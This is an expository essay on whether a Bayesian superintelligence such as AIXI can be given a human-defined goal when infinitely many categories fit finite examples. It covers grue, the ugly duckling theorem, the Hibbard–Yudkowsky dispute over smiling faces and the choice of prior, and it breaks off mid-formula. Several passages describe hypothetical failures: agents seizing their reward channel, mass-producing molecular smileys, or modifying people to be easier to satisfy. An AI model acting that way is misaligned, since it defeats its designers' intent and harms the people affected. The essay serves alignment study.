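# Can a Bayesian superintelligence be given a human-defined goal when infinitely many categories fit what we tell it?

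## What does it mean to give a Bayesian superintelligence a human-defined goal?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Theorists often model it as a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The utility function, which is separate from these probabilities, defines the agent's goal by giving each possible outcome a number. Giving the agent a human-defined goal means giving it a utility function that matches something its designers had in mind, such as human happiness or paperclips. But infinitely many utility functions fit whatever the designers write down or show to the agent, and only some of them match what the designers meant.

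### Belief and choice

Suppose an agent in a warehouse has to deal with a box of stationery. It considers two hypotheses: the box holds only paperclips, or it holds paperclips and staples in equal numbers. Four out of five boxes from this supplier hold only paperclips, so the agent starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These starting probabilities are its prior. The agent then reaches in and draws a paperclip. The likelihood of that draw, meaning the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, is 1 if the box holds only paperclips and 0.5 if it is mixed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

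P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

The two products are 0.8 and 0.1, and P(evidence) is their sum, 0.9. Dividing each product by 0.9 gives a posterior, or updated probability, of 8/9 (about 0.89) that the box holds only paperclips and 1/9 (about 0.11) that it is mixed.

Now the agent must either ship the box as it is or sort it by hand first. Suppose shipping a box of pure paperclips has a utility of 10, shipping a mixed box has a utility of −50, and sorting has a utility of 5 either way. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The expected utility of shipping is 8/9 × 10 − 1/9 × 50, or about 3.3, which is less than 5, so the agent sorts. If it instead puts the paperclip back and draws a paperclip again, the posterior for a pure box rises to 16/17 and the expected utility of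 shipping to about 6.5, so the agent ships. If the customer did not mind staples, the utilities would be different, and the agent would have shipped without drawing again, even though its beliefs were the same.

Evidence changes the agent's odds between two hypotheses only if they give that evidence different probabilities. For example, "only paperclips" could be split into two hypotheses, one that the clips were made on a Monday and one that they were made on a Tuesday. Both give every draw the same probability, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many draws the agent sees. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, presents Bayesian updating as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. A hypothesis is ruled out if it gave zero probability to what happened, and the others gain or lose weight by degrees.

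### The universal prior and AIXI

The warehouse agent began with two hypotheses that somebody had thought of. An agent that must cope with any world needs many more. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using every computer program that could generate the agent's observations, and giving each a prior weight of about 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is called the universal prior. If one program is ten bits longer than another, it starts with roughly a thousandth of the weight. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the rationale that the simplest hypothesis that predicts the data is generally correct.

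A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that an interpreter of fixed size can translate between any two such languages, which is why theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, though they allow that it may matter in practice. It can matter a good deal. Under the "dogmatic prior" described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent starts out strongly convinced that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. Such an agent may never depart from the policy, and so never collect the evidence that would correct its belief.

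In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the universal prior with a rule for choosing actions and named the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. To choose an action, it keeps every program that reproduces the whole history so far, runs each one forward under the different actions it might take, and weights the total future reward each program predicts by that program's prior. Because AIXI can adapt later actions to what it will have seen by then, the calculation alternates between averaging over possible inputs and maximising over its own actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) likens this to minimax search in games. No agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although another agent may do better in a particular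 environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is uncomputable, so programmers can only approximate it, using algorithms that improve with more computing power.

AIXI maximises the sum of the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, and its definition contains nothing about what the designers meant those numbers to stand for. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of a machine that is rewarded based on camera images of a big pile of paperclips and may learn to stare at photographs. Soares and Fallenstein likewise expect agents that do very well by AIXI's standard to be the type that seize control of their own observation channel.

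Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, loosen this restriction by showing how to replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because designers may want to specify the goal themselves. These functions still assign values to histories of actions and inputs, so a designer who wants paperclips has to work out which of those histories involve paperclips.

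### Categories, latent variables and ontologies

"Paperclip" is a category, a rule that sorts possible things into members and non-members. People rarely state such rules in full. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo borrows an example from the writer David Chapman, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is correct if "water" means H2O, but the asker meant something to drink. The intended category is the one the asker had in mind, including how they would judge cases that have not come up yet, such as ice cubes or a half-empty bottle of soda water.

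A listener can't directly observe what the asker wants and has to infer it, which makes it a latent variable. For example, the listener hears a sentence, perhaps sees an empty glass, and infers that the asker is thirsty. One reply to Ngo's essay treats the whole puzzle this way. On that view, a sentence can have a fixed meaning in terms of latent variables, as long as those variables include what the speaker intended.

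An ontology is the set of things and variables an agent uses to model the world. The asker's ontology includes bottles, shelves and thirst, and a chemist's includes molecules. A category that is easy to state in one ontology may have no obvious counterpart in another. An agent that tracked only molecules could count the H2O in the refrigerator exactly and still have no variable for "drink".

### Three ways of supplying a goal

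In direct specification, designers write the goal explicitly as a utility function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Petersen quotes, considers this hopeless for complex human goals. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so designers would ultimately have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Paperclips are not much easier to define. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, clips that would snap on first use, or clips in a simulated world. If designers instead provide a sample and ask for "things like this", they still have to define "like", since a thing can resemble the sample in its history or in the dust on its surface.

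Soares and Fallenstein instead favour value learning, in which the agent infers the goal from evidence such as human choices, labels or statements. They observe that a system can learn from examples to pick out cats in photographs, even though nobody can write a rule for doing so. A Bayesian version of value learning treats candidate utility functions as hypotheses. The agent scores an outcome by averaging the utilities that the candidates assign to it, weighting each by the probability that the candidate is right. This requires a criterion for what counts as evidence that a candidate is right. Petersen, who describes the scheme, calls it a mystery how designers could specify that criterion in detail.

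Indirect specification means writing down a procedure, or a pointer to people, that would determine the goal. For example, Bostrom suggests having the system work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. The instruction can be short because it refers to the operators instead of spelling out the goal. In practice this overlaps with value learning, since the agent would have to learn a lot about the operators before it could follow the instruction.

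On any of these routes, it is not enough for the agent to know what people want. Soares and Fallenstein draw an analogy with natural selection, which made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. Learning this does not turn people against contraceptives. An agent whose utility function gives its designers' intentions no role could likewise model those intentions perfectly and use the model only to predict the designers' behavior.

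The problem can now be put in three steps:

1. The agent needs a rule that covers every outcome it could bring about. It compares outcomes in order to choose between them, so a gap in the rule is a gap in its choices. A very capable agent can also bring about outcomes that nobody has ever seen.
2. People can supply only a finite amount of text or a finite number of examples.
3. Infinitely many rules agree with that input. Take any rule that fits and reverse its verdict on one case that the input does not settle. The new rule fits just as well, and there is no end of such cases.

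Two rules that give the designers' input the same likelihood are like Monday's and Tuesday's paperclips. The input cannot distinguish them, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. The warehouse agent could ignore the day of manufacture, but here the difference between the rules can determine what the agent does. Twenty-nanometre clips take far less wire than ordinary ones, so an agent whose rule counts them as paperclips will make little else. Similarly, tiny molecular smiley faces would satisfy a literal instruction to maximise smiles.

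### Is the ideal Bayesian agent a useful model?

Ngo doubts that anyone should reason about advanced AI in these terms. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) he imagines a lookup table that already contains the best action for every sequence of inputs a system could receive over the next million years. The table would act just like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would be a bad way to learn about advanced AI, because it does nothing that resembles thinking. He thinks the ideal Bayesian has the same problem. It has to list all possible programs to cover every way the universe could be, and to update on evidence it has to run each of those universes up to the moment the evidence arrives. He considers this a different type of operation from reasoning, one that merely gives the same results in the infinite limit. In his 2024 essay he adds that most of the work of science is constructing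 good models, and that Bayesianism offers almost no help with this.

Researchers who take the ideal seriously concede part of this. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that a real agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about that world. This is awkward for the theory because, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out, Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

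Several commenters on Ngo's 2020 essay defended reasoning from ideals. One compared the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, which sets the limit on the efficiency of heat engines and which any good engine designer should know about. Another listed useful results that computer scientists and physicists get by studying limits. Ngo replied that nobody has an abstraction for intelligence that experience has shown to work well, and that people in such a field can easily overrate the best available mathematics because only proofs look like concrete progress.

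Nate Soares gave another reply, which bears more directly on goals, in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked which problems would remain if computing power were no obstacle, and used chess as his example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal moves. No computer could carry out that search, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but after Shannon people at least understood what work the machine had to do. Faster hardware would not have resolved Poe's difficulty. *Unbounded analysis*, an undated article on the Alignment Forum, states the general principle that if people can't solve a problem with infinite computing power,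 they certainly can't solve it with less. Soares thought that giving a machine a goal was still a problem like Poe's, since nobody could say how to program a computer the size of Jupiter even to make as much diamond as possible.

For the three-step problem, this reply seems right. Extra computing power lets an agent run more programs and compare more outcomes, but it adds nothing to what the designers supplied, so two rules that fitted their input equally well before still do. The reply is not enough to predict what any particular system will do. How a real learner handles cases that its input leaves open depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. In a trained network, that bias need not be based on program length. Genewein and colleagues think that training a large model to predict internet-scale data can count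 as a resource-bounded approximation of the universal ideal, but they leave open how far present-day agents follow the rest of AIXI's design. *Unbounded analysis* itself acknowledges that, because nobody can run the programs it studies, some mistakes that running code would expose are more likely to go uncaught.

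## How many categories fit the same examples?

In a small enough case, we can count every category that agrees with a set of examples. Suppose a machine describes each thing in the warehouse by three yes/no attributes: whether it is metal, whether it is bent into loops, and whether it is longer than a centimetre. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objects. A category includes or excludes each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 categories.

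The designers now label five of the objects as paperclips or not. Each label rules out half of the remaining categories, so 256 falls to 8, one for each way of sorting the other three objects. Each of those three objects belongs to exactly four of the eight categories. If the designers label one of them too, four categories remain, and each of the last two objects belongs to exactly two of them. A Bayesian agent that gave all 256 categories the same prior would therefore learn nothing about the unlabelled objects from the labels, and would give each one a probability of one half of being a paperclip, whether it had seen no labels or seven.

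Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now MIRI, works through a larger case in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), adapting a textbook example about which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each. That makes 24 types of day and 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible categories. Three labelled days still leave more than two million categories that fit.

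A learner does much better if it considers only categories that it can write as a list of requirements, such as "warm and humid, with any sky and any wind". There are only 109 of these, counting the one that rejects every day. Suppose people played on two warm, humid, sunny days, one windy and one calm, and stayed at home on a cold, humid, rainy, windy one. Six of the 109 categories fit. All six exclude every cold day without sun, so the learner can predict that people won't play on cold, cloudy days, even though nobody labelled any. But it can't represent "sunny or warm", so it will never find the right rule if that is the one. It can make predictions because it ruled out millions of other categories before it saw any evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

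With forty yes/no attributes, there are over a trillion possible objects, and a learner open to every category would need a label for every object to identify the right one. A learner that considered only categories defined by a list of required attributes might need just 64 labels, if each one eliminated half of the remaining categories. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) then considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. With 65,536 pixels, there are 2^65536 possible images, a number 19,729 digits long, and 2^(2^65536) possible categories. A million labelled images would still leave 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) categories that fit.

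This is still a finite number, because the list of images is finite. The categories in an agent's utility function have to cover more than a fixed list. They are computations that take a description of a possible thing, which can be of any length, and return whether it belongs to the category. Two programs can classify every 256-by-256 image the same way but classify sculptures or arrangements of atoms differently. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, even if we exclude duplicates, such as programs that differ only in steps that don't affect the output.

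### Grue

Discarding the strange categories and keeping the ordinary ones is difficult because it is hard to say which are which. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. There are infinitely many more predicates like this.

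Goodman also showed that we can't exclude grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose some people grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, where "bleen" is the same as "grue" with green and blue swapped. To define "green" for them, you would have to say "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" mentions a time. The definitions in the two languages have the same form, so no test based on form can favour green over grue.

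The tennis learner's restriction has the same weakness. "Warm and humid" is a short list of requirements only because somebody chose temperature and humidity as the attributes.

Goodman's own solution relied on how people have made predictions in the past. They have made many with "green" and hardly any with "grue", and when two hypotheses have done equally well, they prefer the one with the more entrenched word. This seems a fair description of what people do, but it gives a machine no reason to do the same unless it somehow learns from that record. A category that matches the designers' labels until the machine leaves the laboratory, and something else afterwards, has the same form as "grue".

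### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem by Satosi Watanabe poses a problem for designers who want the machine to group things by resemblance instead of by definition, as in the request for "things like this". Suppose the similarity of two things is the number of predicates they share, where a predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing, and suppose every possible predicate counts equally. Then any two different things are as similar as any other two. Watanabe named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling, because it implies that the duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

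Take one duckling and two swans, and treat predicates that are true of the same birds as one predicate. There are then eight predicates, one for each possible group of birds:

- one true of no bird
- three true of a single bird
- three true of a pair of birds
- one true of all three

The two swans share two predicates, the one true of only them (perhaps "is white") and the one true of all three birds. The duckling and the first swan also share two, the one true of only them (perhaps "hatched before noon") and the one true of all three. The duckling and the second swan share two as well.

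In general, given *n* things, a predicate that is true of both members of a pair can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares 2^(*n* − 2) predicates. Among the eight warehouse objects, a paperclip and a wooden plank share 64 categories, and so do two paperclips of different lengths.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds this conclusion barely believable. One way to avoid it is to deny that every predicate picks out a real property, but Blumson argues that several well-known versions of this approach fail. David Armstrong's theory, which rejects negative and "either-or" properties, would leave each thing with at most one property, so no two things would resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give more weight to the natural or important ones. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic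 Work*, does something similar by treating predicates as programs and giving shorter programs more weight, much as the universal prior breaks ties between hypotheses. Things then no longer all resemble each other to the same degree, unless all the weights are equal.

Resemblance depends on the weights, so it can't serve as extra evidence about which category the designers meant. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the emeralds and the duckling as two cases of one theorem about how conclusions depend on language.

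### The dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky used the image count in an argument with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) had argued against controlling intelligent machines with rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought rules were always ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines values instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not. Hibbard saw some of the risks, and warned that if the reward depended on a single number such as average happiness, a machine might be rewarded for causing the deaths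 of unhappy people.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted this proposal. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would group a tiny picture of a smiley face with the smiling humans. If so, a superintelligence hard-wired to that network might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, treats this as a technical failure, in which the code runs as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. He compared it to a story about an army network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the many versions of that story and concludes that it probably never happened, so it is best read as a parable.

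In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and molecular smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, because they described a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports this objection with approval and adds that reducing happiness to a number of smileys can hardly be a sign of intelligence.

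Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 by distinguishing discrimination from classification. A machine can discriminate between two pictures by detecting that their pixels differ, but to classify them it needs a rule about which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that rule. He pointed out that if the army had wanted a weather detector, a network that had learned to detect tanks would have seemed stupid instead.

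He illustrated the point with two sets of data. In the version he published in 2008, the machine trains on eleven labelled items and meets eleven new ones after it has become superintelligent. Two of the categories that fit the training labels are these:

| Items | Training label | Intended category | Rival category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
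| A fourth human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

The training labels fit both columns perfectly. In fact they fit all 2^11 = 2,048 ways of sorting the new items.

Hibbard replied on 15 June that people widely agree about classifications, which is how they understand each other when they talk. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" described the aim better than "recognize as accurately as any human".

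The charge of contradiction fails because a machine can tell a molecular smiley from a human face every time and still count both as smiles. The argument from consensus is better. Every human child faces the same enormous number of possible categories, yet people end up sorting smiles in much the same way, so some inductive bias must be enough to produce that agreement. But Hibbard inferred that a machine would share this consensus from the premise that reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is adequate for intelligence in both humans and machines. He also insisted that reinforcement learning is a very broad framework that many different algorithms could implement. That breadth makes it a weak guide to how a particular learner will treat new cases.

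### Boundaries that depend on values

Yudkowsky also expected trouble because, he argues in *Magical Categories*, the boundary of "smile" depends on what the judge wants. Hibbard can see at once that a molecular smiley face doesn't count, because he knows he doesn't want a machine to make them. Somebody sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls such a category "unnatural", meaning that its boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values.

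In his clearest example, someone trains a machine on correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. The labels would not help the machine decide whether it was murder to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman who was still breathing but had severe brain damage, and neither would more pictures from the same period. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the moral considerations her case raised had no effect on how anyone labelled the pictures.

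The designers could in principle label all eight objects in the warehouse because they already knew which ones were paperclips, but people had to argue about life support before they could reach a verdict. The missing information is therefore partly about the people judging, and some of it does not exist until they decide. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "magical categories" for short words, such as "good", that people expect to convey all this information to a machine by themselves.

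This matters more for some words than for others. Hibbard is surely right that nearly everyone agrees on the boundary of "human face". And now that Yudkowsky has raised the case of molecular smileys, anyone could add a few to the training set with the label "not a smile". But that would remove only the categories that get this case wrong, and leave all the others, including those that go wrong on cases nobody has thought of. Happiness, which Hibbard wanted the machines to care about, seems much closer to the life-support example than to faces.

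### Recognition and maximisation

Even if the designers taught a machine exactly which expressions people would call smiles, Yudkowsky thought the result would be a disaster. While the machine was weak, it could only get smiles by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. These would be real smiles by the designers' own standard, so better recognition would not help. The mistake is to maximise smiles when people care about the happiness that smiles usually indicate.

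Both problems end with a galaxy full of smiles, so they are easy to confuse. In the first, the machine's category includes things that people would reject, while in the second, the category is correct but was the wrong thing to maximise. Maximising also makes the first problem worse. A recogniser that sorts photographs may never meet the odd cases it gets wrong, but a powerful agent will mass-produce them if they take few resources to make, like the 20-nanometre paperclips.

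By 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning. One part would learn to recognise people and their happiness, with those people's agreement as its reward, and another would learn how to make them happy. On 6 June 2006 Yudkowsky said he saw no relevant difference between the old plan and the new one. Hibbard told him the next day that he no longer supported hard-wired recognition. Yudkowsky later suggested that the new machine might build tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" This is the same recognition problem, because the machine would have to count the speakers as people agreeing with it.

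Hibbard (2012) admits in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, a fault similar to the wired faces. He thought this made the argument about smiley faces moot. The fault is reason enough not to build the 2001 design, but the question about categories remains, because a designer who wanted to forbid such modifications would have to say which changes to a person count, since education also changes people.

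### From counting to prediction

Nearly all the categories that fit the examples are strange, but that doesn't mean a machine will almost certainly pick a strange one. The warehouse agent that weighted all 256 categories equally didn't settle on any category before it had seen every label. To generalise, a learner must weight some categories more than others, and the risk then depends on how much weight the strange ones have in total, however many there are. Later critics of counting arguments about AI make a similar point.

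Yudkowsky made the same point himself in 2008, when he wrote that a machine's choice of classification depends on how it performs induction and is not a property of the training data. If an agent started with 99 per cent of its prior probability on the intended category, correct labels would never lower that probability below 99 per cent, even if infinitely many other categories fitted every label.

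## How does a Bayesian agent choose which regularities to model and act on?

A Bayesian agent keeps every hypothesis that fits its data rather than settling on a single regularity. It weights each hypothesis by its prior and likelihood, then predicts with the weighted average. Often a few hypotheses end up with nearly all the weight, and the agent then behaves as if it had chosen them. A guessing game about numbers shows how far evidence can narrow the hypotheses and where the agent has to rely on its prior.

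### The number game

Somebody thinks of a category of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and picks four members at random: 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people guess that the category is the powers of two. The examples don't prove this, since 2^96 categories contain all four numbers, including "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32".

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum gave eight people examples of numbers from a set and asked them to rate how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. When the only example was the number 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers like 8 and 17. After four examples that were all powers of two, they rated other powers of two close to 1 and all other numbers close to 0. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to numbers further from the examples.

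Tenenbaum explains these results with a rule he calls the size principle. If somebody picks at random from a category with *s* members, each member has a probability of 1/*s*, so *n* examples have a likelihood of (1/*s*)^*n*. The range contains six powers of two and fifty even numbers, so the four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. If the category were the even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two.

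But the size principle also favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two", by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. Murphy (2006) points out in *Bayesian concept learning* that only the prior can rule out this unnatural category. The table shows an agent that considers just three categories, first with equal priors and then with priors of 60, 39 and 1 per cent, in row order.

| Category | Members | Likelihood of the four examples | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from unequal priors |
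|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | 32.5% | 94.9% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 67.5% | 5.0% |

The category that contains only 16, 8, 2 and 64 has the highest likelihood. An agent that chose a category by likelihood alone would therefore never expect a fifth member.

More examples could settle which category is right. If it is the powers of two, each new draw has a one in six chance of being 32, and a single 32 eliminates the category that excludes it. This works because 32 can be drawn, whereas someone who photographs smiles at random can't photograph a molecular smiley face, since none exist. A category that includes such faces therefore gives the photographs the same likelihood as one that leaves them out, and the size principle doesn't favor either.

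The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. Murphy contrasts drawing examples from the category with picking numbers first and then labelling each one as a member or a non-member. With labelled examples, every category that fits has a likelihood of 1, whatever its size. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three categories that fit: "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers below 100". It would give 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance, and seeing more powers of two wouldn't change those figures. The warehouse labels and Yudkowsky's labelled pictures were of this type, so the agent couldn't use category size to choose between the categories that fit.

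### Where the prior came from

Tenenbaum's full model accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Its 5,083 categories are either mathematical (such as "square numbers" or "numbers ending in 3") or intervals (such as "16 to 23"). A version without the size principle accounts for 74 per cent, and a version that picks the smallest category that fits, instead of averaging, accounts for 47 per cent.

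"Powers of two except 32" isn't on the list, so its prior is zero. Tenenbaum chose the two groups because they matched patterns in how people judge the similarity of the digits 0 to 9. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people generalise roughly as a Bayesian agent would if it started with human categories, but it can't show that a Bayesian agent would start with those categories.

Tenenbaum also tested how people learn words, by showing them photographs with captions in an invented language. After one example of a "blicket", they were unsure how widely the word applied, but three Dalmatians, all called blickets, convinced them that it meant Dalmatians. The model fits these answers even better, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation. Again, he built the list of possible meanings from people's own similarity judgements.

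Background knowledge can change the prior even when the examples stay the same. In Murphy's illustration, someone hears the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If the numbers come from an arithmetical rule, 400 seems a likely member of the set and 1183 an unlikely one. If they are healthy levels of some substance in the blood, 1183 seems likely and 400 unlikely.

Learners can also differ in how they use evidence. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) used AI agents to search for models that fitted 272,700 human responses to the number game. In one model they found, each example counts as weaker evidence than it would for an ideal Bayesian. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model now long out of date. After a single example,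 it rarely accepted any other number, whereas people generalised at once. A model that uses likelihood alone fitted its answers better than Tenenbaum's model did.

### Simplicity depends on a language

If an agent can't take its prior from people, the usual suggestion is that it should favour simple categories. People seem to do this too. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) reviews evidence that they find complex concepts harder to learn. The universal prior makes this preference exact by halving a program's weight for every extra bit. If "except 32" adds ten bits to the program for the powers of two, the shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The four examples roughly halve this lead, leaving odds of about 490 to 1 in favour of "powers of two".

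Now suppose the programming language has a built-in word for the set 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64. A programmer has to write that word and add "and also 32" to get the powers of two. If the addition takes ten bits, the same examples leave odds of about 2,100 to 1 *against* "powers of two".

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary language such as Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros followed by ones. In a language whose basic operations resemble "grue", the program that switches to ones can be shorter, and an agent that uses this language will then expect a one next. Neth calls a machine that runs such a language "gruesome".

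Choosing the agent's language would be easier if one language were the natural choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to find such a language by weighting each machine according to how short a program other machines need to simulate it. He looked for weights that would stay stable under this process, but none exist. Designers could instead require that a short program translate the agent's language into some reference language, but then they would have to choose the reference language.

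### When the constant matters

The standard reply is that the choice of language costs only a constant. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, states the theorem behind it. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. For any two universal languages U and V there is a number *c* such that, for every *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter and doesn't depend on *x*. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent using the universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic sequence that a program can generate, and that changing the language changes this limit only by a constant. A fixed number of extra mistakes is negligible over an infinite sequence.

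The difference between languages isn't negligible when the data are short. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two languages and then let the data grow, the difference per observation shrinks to nothing, but if we fix the data first, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. The designers of a goal are in the second situation, because they have a finite set of examples and somebody still has to choose the language. A difference of 1,000 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of 2^1000, and four numbers are too little data to offset that.

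More data help only if they bear on the question. If nobody ever labels a 20-nanometre paperclip, the agent's odds on whether such clips count remain the initial odds set by its language. A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't limit their severity, since a single mistake could be to turn a planet's iron into such clips.

For agents that act, Leike and Hutter show that there is no such theorem. Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which deters an agent from leaving some arbitrary policy. They mix an ordinary universal prior with a hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the agent first departs from the policy, and predicts no reward from then on. As long as the agent follows the policy, Bayes' rule therefore never shifts weight between the two. The agent will leave the policy only if it expects almost no reward from staying.

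The constant can be tiny here. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent keeps its policy as long as it expects a reward of more than a thousandth, the dogmatic language needs only ten extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, it will keep that policy, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right. Adding a drive to explore can make the agent abandon its dogma, but they warn that this requires actions the agent knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

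Real machines can't run the universal prior, and approximating it doesn't settle the choice of language. Sterkenburg shows that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of language and some limit on computing time. We therefore can't predict how a trained network will treat a new case just from knowing that it approximates the universal prior. Sterkenburg advises finding out what inductive bias a learner has, since every learner has one.

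### When agents with different priors come to agree

Another result is that differences between priors can eventually stop mattering, provided that no agent gives the truth zero probability. Suppose one warehouse agent starts out 80 per cent sure that a box holds only paperclips, and another is only 10 per cent sure. Both think that the box otherwise holds equal numbers of paperclips and staples. They watch somebody draw ten paperclips, returning each one before drawing the next. The first agent is now 99.98 per cent sure and the second 99.1 per cent, so the gap between them has shrunk from 70 percentage points to less than one. But a third agent that gave a box of only paperclips no chance would still expect a staple on the next draw with 50 per cent probability, however many paperclips it saw.

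David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities over all possible endless streams of observations. Suppose P gives a positive probability to every event to which Q gives one. Mathematicians then say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. If both agents update on the same stream, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event *A* shrinks to zero:

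sup over *A* of |P(*A* | first *n* observations) − Q(*A* | first *n* observations)| → 0 as *n* grows

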